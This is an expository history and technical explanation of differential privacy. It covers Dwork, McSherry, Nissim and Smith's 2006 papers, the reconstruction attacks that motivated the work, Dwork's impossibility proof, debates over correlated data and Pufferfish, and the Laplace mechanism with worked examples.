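# The invention of differential privacy by Cynthia Dwork and co-authors in 2006

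## The problem, the two papers and who did what

Differential privacy is a mathematical definition of what it means to publish statistics about a group of people without exposing any one of them. Roughly, a way of publishing meets the definition if every possible output would have been almost as likely with any one person's record missing or changed. The definition first appeared in print in 2006, in two papers. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith stated it under another name in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, along with a general method for meeting it. A few months later, in *Differential Privacy*, Dwork gave it its present name and argued that a more ambitious kind of privacy cannot be achieved.

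The problem concerns statistical databases, which are collections of records about people, held so that others can learn facts about the group. The curator is the trusted party that has the true data and decides what to release. Dwork and Smith (2009), in *Differential Privacy for Statistics*, recall that they had the US Census Bureau in mind as the curator when the work began in the summer of 2002. A curator can compute and publish a batch of tables, after which it can destroy the data. Or it can keep the data and answer the public's questions as they arrive. Dwork and Smith thought only of the batch version at first. The strongest early results came from the question-and-answer version, probably because a curator who answers only what people ask has fewer answers to protect.

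The curator is assumed to be honest. The threat comes from readers of the statistics, some of whom already know a good deal about the people in the database.

### Why exact totals fail

Dwork gave a simple example to Allison Linn, a writer at Microsoft Research. Someone asks how many members of the US House of Representatives have sickle cell trait, then asks how many members other than the Speaker have it. Each answer is a single number about several hundred people and, on its own, seems to reveal nothing about any one member. But if the first answer is 30 and the second is 29, the Speaker has the trait.

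A rule against publishing counts for small groups would not help here, since both groups are large. Each answer is harmless alone, but subtracting one from the other causes harm, so a curator who vets questions one at a time will miss it.

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a standard for what the curator should guarantee: nothing about an individual should be learnable from the database that could not be learned without it. This closely resembles semantic security, which Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali defined for encryption in 1982. Semantic security requires that an eavesdropper who sees the ciphertext (the scrambled message) learn nothing about the message that was not learnable without seeing it. Dalenius's goal is the same requirement, with the published statistics in place of the ciphertext and facts about one person in place of the message.

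Dwork and her co-authors came to the goal from cryptography. Dwork and Smith say that they did not know of Dalenius's paper and took semantic security as their model. They tried to prove that access to the database would not help an attacker compromise anyone's privacy, under a specific meaning of "compromise". They could not prove it once they let the attacker hold arbitrary auxiliary information, meaning anything known from sources other than the database. It turned out that no database that tells its users anything useful can meet this standard, although encryption can.

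The practical question was then how much a curator could safely answer. The natural fix for the Speaker's case is to add a random number, called noise, to each count before releasing it. This also fails if the noise is added carelessly. Dwork and Smith point out that if the noise is as likely to be positive as negative, an attacker can ask the same question many times and average the answers until the noise cancels. The curator could log each answer and repeat it whenever the same question comes back. But an attacker can phrase one question in many ways, and if the query language is rich enough, no program can always recognise that two phrasings are equivalent.

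An attacker does not need to repeat questions, as Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim showed in 2003 in *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy*. They considered a minimal database of n people, each with one secret bit, 0 or 1. A user names any subset of the people, and the curator returns the number of 1s in that subset, plus noise. Dinur and Nissim asked how large the noise must be to stop a reconstruction attack, in which someone recovers individual records by combining many published statistics.

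Suppose every answer is within E of the true count and the attacker has unlimited computing power. The attacker asks about every possible subset of the n people, then searches for a list of n zeros and ones that agrees with every answer to within E. At least one such list exists, because the true one qualifies. If the attacker's list had a 1 for more than 2E people whose true bit is 0, then for the subset containing exactly those people, the true count would be zero and the list's count would be more than 2E. No answer could be within E of both, so the list can't contain that many such errors. By the same reasoning, it has a 0 for at most 2E people whose true bit is 1. The list is therefore wrong about at most 4E people. With a million people and noise of at most 1,000, the attacker gets at least 99.6% of the bits right.

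The noise therefore has to grow in proportion to n against this attacker. Asking about every subset of a million people is impractical, and Dinur and Nissim also considered an efficient attacker, whose computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The noise must still be at least on the order of √n against that attacker. Dwork and colleagues summarise the result as showing that, with less noise, the attacker can produce a copy of the database that is wrong about, say, 0.01% of the entries.

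In their 2004 paper *Privacy-Preserving Datamining on Vertically Partitioned Databases*, Dwork and Nissim wrote that the noise these results require would make the database "almost useless". That description fits the unlimited attacker better than the efficient one. Noise proportional to n overwhelms every count, whereas √n is about the size of ordinary sampling error, the chance error from surveying these n people and not others. Statisticians already accept error of that size. But Dinur and Nissim had shown only that less noise than √n fails, not that √n is safe.

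### Cutting off the questions

Dwork was a cryptographer at Microsoft Research. She has said several times that her interest in privacy came from conversations with the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who was asking what privacy in public could mean once there were video cameras everywhere. Dwork told the journalist Julia Angwin that she wanted to find a part of that question that mathematics could help answer, and she settled on the statistical analysis of private data. She then met Nissim, who, like Dinur, thought the theorem the two of them had proved was the "death knell" for the whole enterprise.

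Dwork found a way round this by thinking about Microsoft's Hotmail service, which had about 500 million users. To rebuild a database of that size, an attacker would need roughly as many answers as there were users, and she realised that nobody could ask the system 500 million questions without being noticed and thrown off. When Nissim visited, she asked him what would happen if they cut off the questioning early. By her account, this was the start of what became differential privacy.

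The idea appeared in print almost immediately. Dwork and Nissim note that the section of the 2003 paper on a limited number of queries was already joint work with Dwork. Their 2004 paper extended this work from one secret bit per person to many attributes, and to separate databases that each hold different attributes of the same people.

That 2004 paper assumes an attacker who knows every record in the database except the target's. The proof tracks the attacker's confidence that some fact is true of the target, measured as the logarithm of the odds. Each noisy answer raises or lowers that confidence by a small step, and more noise makes the step smaller. Because the steps go both ways almost evenly, they largely cancel, and the total change after T answers grows like √T instead of T. Noise on the order of √T is therefore enough to keep the total change small. If T is well below n, this noise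 is well below √n, the minimum that Dinur and Nissim found for unrestricted questioning.

At Hotmail's size, √n is about 22,000. A curator who stopped after 10,000 questions would have a √T of only 100, which is negligible for a count in the millions. But these figures make the result look better than it is, because the 2004 proof also multiplies the noise by roughly the cube of log n, which for 500 million users comes to several thousand. The proof therefore shows how noise grows as databases grow, but would be a poor guide to setting the noise on a real system. Dwork and Nissim also assumed that the records are statistically independent of one another, and listed weakening that assumption as an open problem. They did not address how a curator would enforce the limit on questions, which matters if one attacker can pose as many different users.

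Dwork (2005), in *Sub-linear Queries Statistical Databases*, explained SuLQ, the name the project had acquired. The total number of queries has to be sublinear in n, meaning it grows more slowly than the number of rows. The same year Blum, Dwork and colleagues (2005), in *Practical Privacy*, with McSherry now among the authors, stressed that the noise could be much smaller than the sampling error. The limit on queries also left room for useful analysis. Dwork and Smith credit that paper with showing that a relatively small number of counting queries is enough for a good deal of standard data mining, including decision trees, a broad class of learning algorithms, and a common method of sorting records into clusters.

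The earlier work concerned counts and sums. In 2006, Dwork and colleagues let the user ask for almost any numerical function of the whole database, and set the noise by the function's sensitivity, the most that one person's record can change the answer. They also defined privacy by comparing how likely the answers are on two nearly identical databases. Their earlier papers had used this comparison in the proofs, but had defined privacy by comparing what an attacker believes before and after seeing the answers.

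### The credit

They called their definition ε-indistinguishability and wrote that it was the same as one Evfimievski, Gehrke and Srikant had published in 2003, "adapted to general interactive protocols".

That earlier work is about a different setting, with no trusted curator. Each person randomly scrambles their own data before handing it over, and the company collecting it corrects for the scrambling in the totals. Researchers had been arguing since 2000 about how to measure the privacy this gives. One proposal was to measure how much information, on average, the scrambled data carry about the true data. Evfimievski and colleagues objected that a low average can hide rare cases in which a scrambled record reveals its owner's true data almost completely. They looked at the worst case instead, and counted it as a breach if an observer's belief in some property of a person could rise from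 below one threshold to above another, say from under 10% to over 90%. To prevent breaches, they limited how much more likely any scrambled value can be under one true value than under another, a method they called amplification. It works whatever the distribution of the original data.

A cap on that ratio is the core of differential privacy, so the core is at least three years older than the name. It also originated separately from the SuLQ papers. According to Dwork and Nissim, Evfimievski's group worked at the same time as Dinur and Nissim but independently of them. Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith added a lot in 2006 by extending the idea to a curator who holds everyone's records and answers a sequence of questions, each of which can depend on earlier answers, and by introducing the rule that ties the noise to sensitivity. Elsewhere in the same paper, they fairly describe the 2003 definition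 as a special case of theirs.

The acknowledgements at the end of Dwork's single-author paper are the best record of who did what among the four. She thanks Nissim for introducing her to interactive privacy mechanisms. A mechanism is the randomized procedure that turns the true data into what the curator publishes. She writes that the impossibility result, which motivated differential privacy, is joint work with the cryptographer Moni Naor. (The two published it as Dwork and Naor (2010), *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*.) She attributes the definition, the mechanism and the theorems about it to joint work with McSherry. She says Nissim and Smith investigated the "related notion" of ε-indistinguishability and were the first to notice that histograms, tables that count how many people fall into each of many categories, have low sensitivity however many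 categories there are. She calls that example pivotal in convincing her that the approach was viable.

This does not fully match the other paper. All four signed *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity*, and Dwork says in a footnote that the mechanism first appeared there and that the proofs are essentially the same. Perhaps two pairs had been working in parallel before they began to collaborate, but the acknowledgements are too brief to establish who thought of what. The "related notion" soon stopped being separate. The abstract of the later journal version of *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* describes its definition as "now known as differential privacy".

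Michael Schroeder, a colleague of Dwork and McSherry at Microsoft, suggested the name "differential privacy", which first appeared in Dwork's paper. That detail comes from *Cynthia Dwork and a Brilliant Idea* (2015), a blog post by the computer scientists Richard Lipton and Kenneth Regan. The post focused on Dwork's paper and gave her the main credit for framing the idea. Several people, including the inventors, wrote to tell Lipton and Regan about the longer history. The next day they published an apology, *Still A Brilliant Idea* (2015), which named Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith as the inventors, credited Naor for his share of the impossibility proof and listed the precursors from 2000 to 2005, including Evfimievski's paper. They also rewrote the original post.

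"Differential Privacy" has a single author and is named after the idea, so it was likely to get more than its share of the credit. Dwork herself told Angwin that differential privacy has four co-inventors.

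## The proof that useful statistics can always expose someone

Dwork proved in her single-author paper of 2006 that no useful database can meet Dalenius's goal that its readers learn nothing new about any individual. She introduced the proof with an example. Suppose Terry Gross, an American radio interviewer, regards her exact height as a secret, and a database publishes the average heights of women of different nationalities. Someone who already knows that Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman can work out her height by subtracting two inches from the published average. Someone who knows this but can't see the averages learns much less.

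This works even if Gross is not in the database, so neither refusing to take part nor having the curator delete her record would have protected her. Adding a little noise to the average would only add the same error to the attacker's estimate of her height. Dwork retold the story in *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis* with Alan Turing in place of Gross, and added the condition that nobody can feasibly learn the average another way, such as by running a new study. Without that condition, the attacker would not need the database.

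### The parts of the theorem

The example works only if the attacker happens to know a convenient remark. The theorem gives a way to construct such a remark against any useful mechanism. It assumes that the database is drawn from a probability distribution that all parties know and that reflects everything they believed about the data beforehand.

A mechanism that publishes nothing protects everyone perfectly, so the theorem has to exclude it. Dwork does this with a utility vector, w, a string of bits that answer questions about the data. A user should be able to learn most of w from the release but not predict it in advance. The unpredictability has to come from the data, not only from noise the mechanism adds.

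Dwork allows almost any definition of a privacy breach. A breach is a string of bits, such as an encoded diagnosis, and any program that always halts can be used to decide whether a given string is a breach for a given database. The database must nearly always contain some breach to find, and nobody should be able to produce one reliably from the release alone. If somebody could, the mechanism would already have failed and there would be nothing to prove.

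The auxiliary information generator is a program that reads the whole database and outputs a string, z. The attacker and the simulator both receive z, but only the attacker sees the release, so the simulator represents what a person could learn without access to the database. The theorem is that if the distribution meets the conditions above, then for any mechanism and any definition of a breach, there is a generator and an attacker such that the attacker succeeds far more often than any simulator can.

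### Hiding a secret behind the answers

The proof is easiest when the release reveals all of w exactly, as a table of illnesses by age group would. The generator can compute w from the database and use it as a key, which the attacker will get from the release and the simulator won't have.

The raw answers make a poor key because they are partly predictable. For example, anyone can guess that heart disease becomes more common with age. The generator therefore puts the answers through a randomness extractor. This function condenses a long string that is hard to guess as a whole into a shorter string, r, whose bits are very nearly fair coin flips. The extractor also needs a random seed, which the generator can safely include in z.

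The generator then picks a breach, y, of the same length as r, and combines the two by XOR, which writes 0 wherever two strings agree and 1 wherever they differ. With four bits:

| String | Bits |
|---|---|
| The secret, y | 1011 |
| Random bits from the published answers, r | 0110 |
| The auxiliary information, z = y XOR r | 1101 |

The simulator has only z, which is 1101, and the seed. The secret could be 1011 if r is 0110, or 0000 if r is 1101. Each of the 16 possible secrets fits exactly one value of r, and all 16 values of r are equally likely, so z reveals nothing about the secret. The attacker reads the answers in the release, runs the same extractor on them with the same seed, gets 0110, and XORs it with z to recover 1011.

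Cryptographers call this a one-time pad. In the height example, the remark about Lithuanian women corresponds to z and the published average corresponds to r.

The pad works only if r remains unpredictable to someone who knows y, because otherwise z could reveal something about the secret. Dwork therefore assumes that w has enough min-entropy even given the secret. Min-entropy measures how hard a string is to guess. If the most likely value has a probability of 1 in 2^20, the string has 20 bits of min-entropy. To hide a secret of ℓ bits, the published answers need at least ℓ bits of min-entropy even to someone who knows the secret.

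Most mechanisms of interest add noise, so the generator doesn't have access to the noisy version of w that the attacker will see. With an ordinary extractor, even a small difference between the generator's version of w and the attacker's could produce a completely different r. Dwork solved this with fuzzy extractors, which her co-author Adam Smith had developed with Yevgeniy Dodis and Leonid Reyzin to make keys from fingerprints and other readings that vary slightly each time. A fuzzy extractor produces r and a public string p. Anyone who has p and a string close enough to the original can recover r exactly.

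So the generator runs the mechanism itself, gets its own noisy answers, and makes r and p from those. Suppose noisy answers always differ from the true ones in at most 50 places out of 1,000. Then the attacker's noisy answers and the generator's differ in at most 100 places, and a fuzzy extractor that tolerates 100 differences will recover r. The generator knows the true answers but doesn't use them, because p reveals something about whatever it was made from, and the true answers might give away the secret. Noisy answers are safe to use because the theorem assumes that the release alone is safe.

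The attacker then fails only if the database contains no breach of the right length, which happens with probability at most γ. The simulator can still make a lucky guess. Its chance of success is at most μ + ε, where μ is the best chance anyone has of producing a breach without the help of z, and ε is the extractor's error, meaning how far r falls short of perfect randomness. (This ε has nothing to do with the privacy parameter of the same name in differential privacy.) The gap between the attacker's chance and the simulator's is therefore at least

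1 − (γ + μ + ε).

If each of the three were 1%, the gap would be at least 97 percentage points. In the later version, Dwork and Naor subtract a further 2^(−ℓ), which is about one in a million for a 20-bit secret.

The same attack does not work on encryption, which is why semantic security is achievable there. The intended reader of an encrypted message has a decryption key that an eavesdropper lacks. Even someone who knows the message can't predict the ciphertext the eavesdropper will see, so a generator would have nothing to make a pad from. A statistical database has no such key, and the attacker is one of its users. The attacker learns the same useful information from the release as any other user, and a generator who knows the data can work out that information in advance.

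### What the theorem rules out

An obvious objection is that the generator already has the secret and passes it to the attacker in disguise, and that strings like z aren't available in practice. Dwork and Naor concede that their adversary is "arguably contrived", but reply that the theorem shows a limit on any useful mechanism, since "the obstacle is usefulness itself".

This is a good reply for Dalenius's goal. His promise covers all auxiliary information, so one counterexample defeats it, however odd. But the theorem gives no estimate of how often real attackers have damaging auxiliary information, and a curator can't treat the 97-point gap as a level of risk.

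The 2010 paper also shows that the result holds for a batch of published tables as well as for a system that answers questions. The result still holds if attackers have limited computing power, as cryptographers often assume, because the attack takes little computation. Once the generator has a secret to hide, it only has to simulate the mechanism and an ordinary user. None of this makes z any more natural. The height example is better evidence that such information can arise naturally, because people do make remarks of that sort.

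Dwork responded by changing the promise. Gross's height is exposed whether or not she is in the database, so the curator can't promise to keep it secret. The curator can instead promise that any given disclosure will be almost as likely without her record as with it. Something bad may still happen to her, but not because she chose to take part. The theorem still applies to differential privacy, so a differentially private estimate of the average Lithuanian woman's height would reveal Gross's height, to within the noise.

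The theorem does not rule out other promises. *Rethinking Disclosure Prevention with Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues, 2023) still compares what an attacker knows before and after the release, but it limits the factor by which any output can raise the chance of correctly guessing any feature of the data. If the limit is a factor of 10, a detail that an attacker had a one-in-a-million chance of guessing rises to at most one in 100,000, while a fact that the attacker had an even chance of guessing may become certain. Broad facts about a population tend to be easy to guess, so the mechanism can release them and still hide the details peculiar to one dataset. However, the curator has to make assumptions about the distribution that the data came from, which differential privacy does not require.

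### Smokers and relatives

The change of promise is reasonable only if some of what people learn about Gross doesn't count against the database. Dwork argues that any database that teaches people something will change their beliefs about individuals. Someone who thinks that everybody has two left feet will think differently about every person in the data after consulting it, but nobody has lost any privacy. *The Promise of Differential Privacy* (Dwork, 2011) gives a version of her standard example, in which a study finds that smoking causes cancer and the insurance premiums of a smoker called Mary go up, whether or not she was in the study. The finding harms Mary but also helps her, because she joins a programme to give up smoking.

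Ten years later, this argument came up in a dispute over the US census. Kenny and colleagues had used census data to predict the race of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from their names and addresses. The predictions were as accurate with the Census Bureau's new differentially private data as with the 2010 data, and the researchers concluded that the new system might not protect everyone. Dwork, Naor, Nissim, Smith and six others replied in June 2021 with an open letter, *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*. They argued that to call such a prediction a breach "is to define science to be a privacy attack", because the predictor captures a relationship between name, place and ethnicity and would give a different answer for the same person at a different address.

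The letter is right that accurate predictions don't show that anyone's census form leaked. But the comparison with smoking is somewhat weak, because the predictor relies on the ethnic makeup of individual census blocks, which may contain only a few households, rather than on anything like a law of nature.

Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala had raised this kind of difficulty in 2011, in "No Free Lunch in Data Privacy". In one of their examples, as Saeidian and colleagues recount it, the medical record of a patient called Bob is perfectly correlated with those of many other patients. Suppose 1,000 other people in the database have a certain disease exactly when Bob does. The number of cases is then 1,001 higher if he is ill than if he isn't. Removing his record changes the number by only one, so adding noise of a few dozen to the published count comfortably satisfies differential privacy,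 but it doesn't hide his diagnosis from someone who knows about the correlation.

Some researchers concluded that differential privacy implicitly assumes that records are independent. Liu, Chakraborty and Mittal made this claim in a blog post, *Differential Privacy is Vulnerable to Correlated Data*, about their attack on data from Gowalla, a location-sharing social network. They used people's friendships to infer their locations from differentially private answers. McSherry objected in the comments that the guarantee holds whatever the correlations, but that it covers the data that come from a person and was never meant to cover every fact about them. He wrote that if a relative contributes a genome to a study, it is an interesting ethical question whether you have the right to stop them. Mittal replied that in social and genetic data, withholding your own record often won't keep your information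 private, and that engineers who apply differential privacy as a black box may give users less protection than they expect.

McSherry was right about the mathematics. In *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*, Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2017) explain the confusion as one between correlation and causation. In their example, a mother and son, Ada and Byron, both join a survey about a genetic disease. Changing what Ada reports alters one record, and differential privacy limits the effect on the output without assuming anything about the other records. Changing Ada's genes would also alter Byron's record, and the effect could be twice as large. Differential privacy does not limit what a reader can infer about Ada.

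Mittal's worry still applies, because users may care more about what a reader can infer. But the two sides disagree less than they seem to. In *Designing Statistical Privacy For Your Data*, Machanavajjhala and Kifer accept that it may be harmless for a neighbour to infer from a smoking study that Bob, a chain-smoker, is likely to get cancer. They think his family's medical history may need protection, however, because it concerns a few particular people and predicts his own illnesses even without his record. They also think Dwork's kind of comparison suits a social network where the friends' profiles are already public. The two sides still disagree about how small a group can be before a trend within it counts as private information about its members, which a theorem can't settle.

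### Pufferfish

Kifer and Machanavajjhala also proposed a rival definition, Pufferfish, which protects correlated data directly. The curator specifies pairs of statements to keep indistinguishable, such as "Bob has cancer" and "Bob does not have cancer", and a set of distributions that could plausibly have produced the data, including its correlations. Under each distribution, every output must be almost equally likely whichever statement in a pair is true. An attacker who assumes any one of these distributions will then change their odds that Bob has cancer only slightly after seeing the output.

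Pufferfish's weakness is that its protection can fail when a mechanism is used repeatedly. *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a database that holds one secret bit per person, each set by a fair coin flip. Suppose three people have bits 1, 0 and 1. Half the time, the mechanism reports whether the second and third bits each differ from the first, here 1 and 0. The rest of the time, it reports the XOR of all three bits, here 0. Either report alone leaves each person's bit equally likely to be 0 or 1, so by Pufferfish's definition it leaks nothing. An attacker with both reports can XOR 1, 0 and 0 to get the first bit, 1, and then work out the other two. Exposing the whole database takes three runs on average.

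Bai and colleagues, including Kifer, then asked what would prevent this. They wanted Pufferfish to compose linearly, meaning that the total privacy loss from separate releases is at most the sum of their individual losses. They proved that this requires extra conditions, which compare, for example, a database in which Bob has cancer with databases in which he does not. For any output, the logarithm of its probability on the first database may exceed a weighted average of the logarithms of its probabilities on the others by at most a fixed amount. A condition in the style of differential privacy is the special case that puts all the weight on a single database. If the guarantee must also survive any further computation on the output, all the conditions that remain after removing redundant ones must be of this special kind. The proof assumes finite sets of possible databases and outputs, which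 is not very restrictive in practice.

This supports differential privacy as a tool but does not answer the objection about Bob's relatives. The two databases in such a condition may differ in more than one record, and a mechanism that meets the usual standard can still leak too much when records are linked. Bai and colleagues recommend starting with a differentially private mechanism and tightening its setting according to how strongly one person's data influence everyone else's. For an infectious disease, the curator would estimate how much one patient raises the risk for family, friends and acquaintances. An upper limit for each group is enough, though a loose one means more noise than necessary.

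## The definition and the Laplace mechanism

Dwork wrote her promise, that any outcome should be almost as likely without a person's record as with it, as an inequality. A mechanism K gives ε-differential privacy if

Pr[K(D1) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[K(D2) ∈ S]

for every pair of neighbouring databases, D1 and D2, and every set S of possible outputs.

Neighbouring databases differ in one person's record. K(D1) is the mechanism's output on D1, and S can be any set of outputs, such as all published counts over 100. The probabilities come only from the mechanism's random numbers, and the formula makes no assumption about how likely D1 or D2 is.

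The factor exp(ε) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power ε, and the choice of ε is a matter of policy. At ε = 0.1 the factor is 1.105, so an outcome can be at most 10.5% more likely on one database than on its neighbour. At ε = 1 an outcome can be up to about 2.7 times as likely. At ε = 0 the probabilities must be equal. Changing one record at a time can turn any database into any other of the same size, so the output would not depend on the data.

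The inequality also holds with D1 and D2 swapped, so the ratio of the two probabilities lies between exp(−ε) and exp(ε). This rules out publishing exact results. Unless it ignores the data, a mechanism with no randomness gives different outputs on some pair of neighbours. The output for one neighbour then has probability 1 on that neighbour and 0 on the other, which makes the ratio infinite.

A technique that the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965 already fits the definition. People answer an embarrassing yes-or-no question with the help of a private coin flip, so no single answer is reliable. In the version that Dwork and colleagues give, each person tells the truth with probability exp(ε)/(1 + exp(ε)), which is 73% at ε = 1, and otherwise gives the opposite answer. The probability of either reply then differs by a factor of at most exp(ε) between people whose true answer is yes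 and people whose true answer is no.

### Why the definition limits a ratio

Cryptographers more often compare two distributions by the largest gap between the probabilities they give to the same set of outputs, and require this gap to be negligible. Dwork and colleagues pointed out that useful statistics can't meet that standard. Changing n records, one at a time, turns a database of n ill people into one of n healthy people. If each change moved the probabilities by much less than 1/n, all n changes together would hardly move them, and the published output would look the same for both databases. Publishing anything useful therefore requires leakage of at least about 1/n per person.

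But a gap of 1/n in probability still allows a mechanism that exposes someone completely on every run, by picking one person at random and publishing their whole record. With a million people, changing Alice's record changes the probability of any set of outputs by at most one in a million.

The limit on the ratio rules this out. The output "Alice: ill" has a probability of one in a million if Alice is ill and zero if she is healthy, so no finite ε can bound the ratio. In the journal version, Dwork and colleagues reject what they call a "lottery" philosophy, which sacrifices a few people's privacy on every run.

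A common later relaxation, (ε, δ)-differential privacy, adds a small number δ to the right-hand side of the inequality. A δ of 1/n would again allow the random-record mechanism, so δ must be much smaller. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) describes the original definition as the strongest of these definitions, but notes that it can overstate the risk people face, even from very powerful attackers.

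### What ε means for an attacker's beliefs

Suppose an attacker knows every record except Alice's and thinks she is as likely to be ill as healthy. Only two databases are then possible, and they are neighbours. By Bayes' rule, seeing the output multiplies the attacker's odds by the ratio of the output's probabilities on those two databases, which is at most exp(ε). At ε = 0.1, odds of 1 to 1 become at most 1.105 to 1, a belief of 52.5%. At ε = 1, they become at most 2.718 to 1, or 73%, and an attacker who began with a 1% suspicion would end with at most 2.7%.

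The limit can also be stated in terms of false accusations, similar to a 2010 result by Larry Wasserman and Shuheng Zhou. Suppose the attacker uses the output to decide whether Alice is ill, with a rule that would wrongly accuse her 5% of the time if she were healthy. If she is ill, the attacker will correctly identify her as ill at most 5.5% of the time at ε = 0.1, and at most 13.6% at ε = 1.

An attacker who knows less about the other people may update their beliefs about Alice by more than this, as in the smoking study, because they also learn about everyone else from the output.

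### Sensitivity and the proof

To meet the definition, the curator needs to know how much one person's data can change the answer. The sensitivity of a query f, written Δf, is the largest difference between f(D1) and f(D2) over all neighbouring databases. If f returns a list of numbers, the difference is the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding entries. A count has a sensitivity of 1. The sum of people's ages has a sensitivity of 100 if the curator caps ages at 100, and no finite sensitivity if ages have no upper limit.

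The Laplace mechanism publishes the true answer plus random noise y, whose probability density is

p(y) = (1/2b) × exp(−|y|/b).

The density has a sharp peak at zero and falls away equally on both sides. The number b is the scale, and the curator sets it to Δf/ε. The proof that this is enough takes three lines. Let p(t | D) be the density of publishing the answer t when the database is D. Then

p(t | D1) / p(t | D2) = exp((|t − f(D2)| − |t − f(D1)|) / b)

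≤ exp(|f(D1) − f(D2)| / b)

≤ exp(Δf / b) = exp(ε).

The first line substitutes the density formula into the ratio. The second holds because the distances from t to the two true answers can't differ by more than the distance between those answers. The third uses the definition of sensitivity and the choice of b. Since the bound holds for every t, it also holds for any set S of answers.

Shifting a Laplace curve sideways by Δf changes its height at any point by at most a fixed factor. The tails of a Gaussian curve fall increasingly fast, so the same shift can change its height by an arbitrarily large factor. Gaussian noise therefore satisfies only the (ε, δ) version of the definition.

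The original papers contain some errors, none of which affects the argument. Dwork prints the condition on the scale as ε/Δf instead of Δf/ε. As printed, stricter privacy would mean less noise. Both 2006 papers also give the standard deviation as equal to the scale, when it is √2 times the scale. The journal version corrects the standard deviation but puts the scale in the wrong place in one of its density formulas.

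### A count of 130

The chance that Laplace noise is larger than k times its scale, in either direction, is exp(−k), which is 5% when k is about 3. So about 95% of published answers differ from the true answer by less than three times the scale.

| ε | Highest belief from even odds | Noise scale for a count | 95% of answers fall between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 10 | 100 and 160 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 2 | 124 and 136 |
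| 1 | 73% | 1 | 127 and 133 |

The noise doesn't depend on the size of the database, so an error of 30, which would be serious in a count of 130, is trivial in a count of 130,000. Among a million people, a count near half a million has a sampling error of about 500, while the noise at ε = 0.1 has a standard deviation of 14. Warner's technique protects people without a trusted curator, but its error is roughly √n times that of the Laplace mechanism, or about a thousand times here.

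The mechanism works badly for queries, such as the median, whose answer one person could change drastically in some unlikely database. Suppose 101 people have incomes between zero and $1 million. If 51 of them earn nothing and 50 earn $1 million, changing one record can move the median from zero to $1 million. The sensitivity is therefore $1 million, and the noise overwhelms the answer, even if no single record in the actual data would move the median by more than a few dollars. The curator can't simply fit the noise to the actual data, because the amount of noise could then reveal something about the data. In 2007 Nissim, Sofya Raskhodnikova and Smith found a safe way to fit the noise to the data, called smooth sensitivity.

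### Histograms, and two kinds of neighbour

Suppose the curator wants to publish a table that divides people among 100 cells, by region and age for example. Each person is in only one cell, so adding or removing a record changes only one count, by 1, and the sensitivity of the whole table is 1. The curator can treat the table as one query and add noise with a scale of 1/ε to every cell, which is 10 at ε = 0.1. The scale would be the same for a table with a million cells. If the curator instead treated the 100 cells as separate queries and divided ε equally among them, the noise in each would have a scale of 100/ε, or 1,000.

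Dwork gives this sensitivity as 1. In the other 2006 paper, Dwork and colleagues give 2, because they fix the size of the database and define neighbouring databases as those that differ in one record. Replacing a record can lower the count in one cell by 1 and raise the count in another by 1. With that convention, the joint analysis needs a fiftieth of the noise instead of a hundredth.

Blum, Ligett and Roth (2013), in *A Learning Theory Approach to Noninteractive Database Privacy*, explain that if neighbours differ by a replacement, an observer can hardly tell whether someone submitted true or false information. They add that an observer can hardly tell whether the person submitted anything if neighbours differ by an addition or removal, and that the size of the database is then also private.

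The same ε therefore means different things in the two papers. Replacing a record amounts to removing one and adding another, so a mechanism with ε = 1 for additions and removals is only guaranteed to have ε = 2 for replacements. An attacker who knows that Alice is in the database and starts with even odds on her diagnosis could then reach 88% confidence, rather than 73%.

A "record" can be something other than a person. Dwork and colleagues consider a social network and ask how many links would have to change before it split into separate pieces. If each record is a link, that number has a sensitivity of 1, but the guarantee then hides only a single friendship, not everything about a person with 200 friends.

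### Building larger analyses

Suppose the curator answers two questions with ε = 0.1 for each. The probability of getting a particular pair of answers is the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second given the first. Each of these probabilities changes by a factor of at most exp(0.1) between neighbours, so their product changes by a factor of at most exp(0.2). In general, the values of ε add up. The values still add up if the user chooses the second question after seeing the first answer, because once that answer is fixed, so is the question.

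Dwork and colleagues described ε as a "privacy budget" that queries use up. The curator sets a total and refuses any query that would exceed it. The refusal reveals nothing about the data, because anyone can work out how much of the budget a query would use without seeing the data.

The budget also limits repeated questions. An attacker who asks for the same count 100 times at ε = 0.1 can average the answers and reduce the noise's standard deviation from 14 to 1.4. But those questions use a total ε of 10, whether or not the curator notices that they are the same, so a curator with a budget of 1 would stop after the tenth.

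The two questions about sickle cell trait in Congress are harmless too. With ε = 0.1 for each, the difference between the two published counts has a standard deviation of 20, which is enough to hide a true difference of 1. The second count excludes the Speaker, so only the first reduces the Speaker's privacy. Even someone who knows every other member's status, and initially thinks the Speaker is as likely to have the trait as not, can become at most 52.5% confident either way.

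If two hospitals with some patients in common each publish statistics with ε = 0.5, the total privacy loss for a shared patient is at most 1, even if the hospitals don't coordinate their releases. This sum is a worst case, and for the (ε, δ) version researchers later proved that the losses from many releases add up more slowly.

By a similar argument, changing the records of c people one at a time multiplies the probabilities by at most exp(ε) each time, so the limit for the group is exp(cε). At ε = 0.1, the limit is 1.65 for a family of five, which still leaves some protection, and about 22,000 for 100 people, which leaves practically none. Dwork expected the protection to disappear as groups grow, since the purpose of the database is to reveal facts about large groups.

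Later processing can't weaken the guarantee, provided it doesn't use the original data again. Suppose an insurer uses the published tables to decide whether to cover Alice. The tables that would lead to a refusal form a set S, and the definition limits how much her record can raise the probability of any such set. At ε = 0.1, if she had a 10% chance of refusal without her record in the database, she has at most an 11.05% chance with it. The curator can therefore also tidy up results, for example by replacing negative counts with zero.

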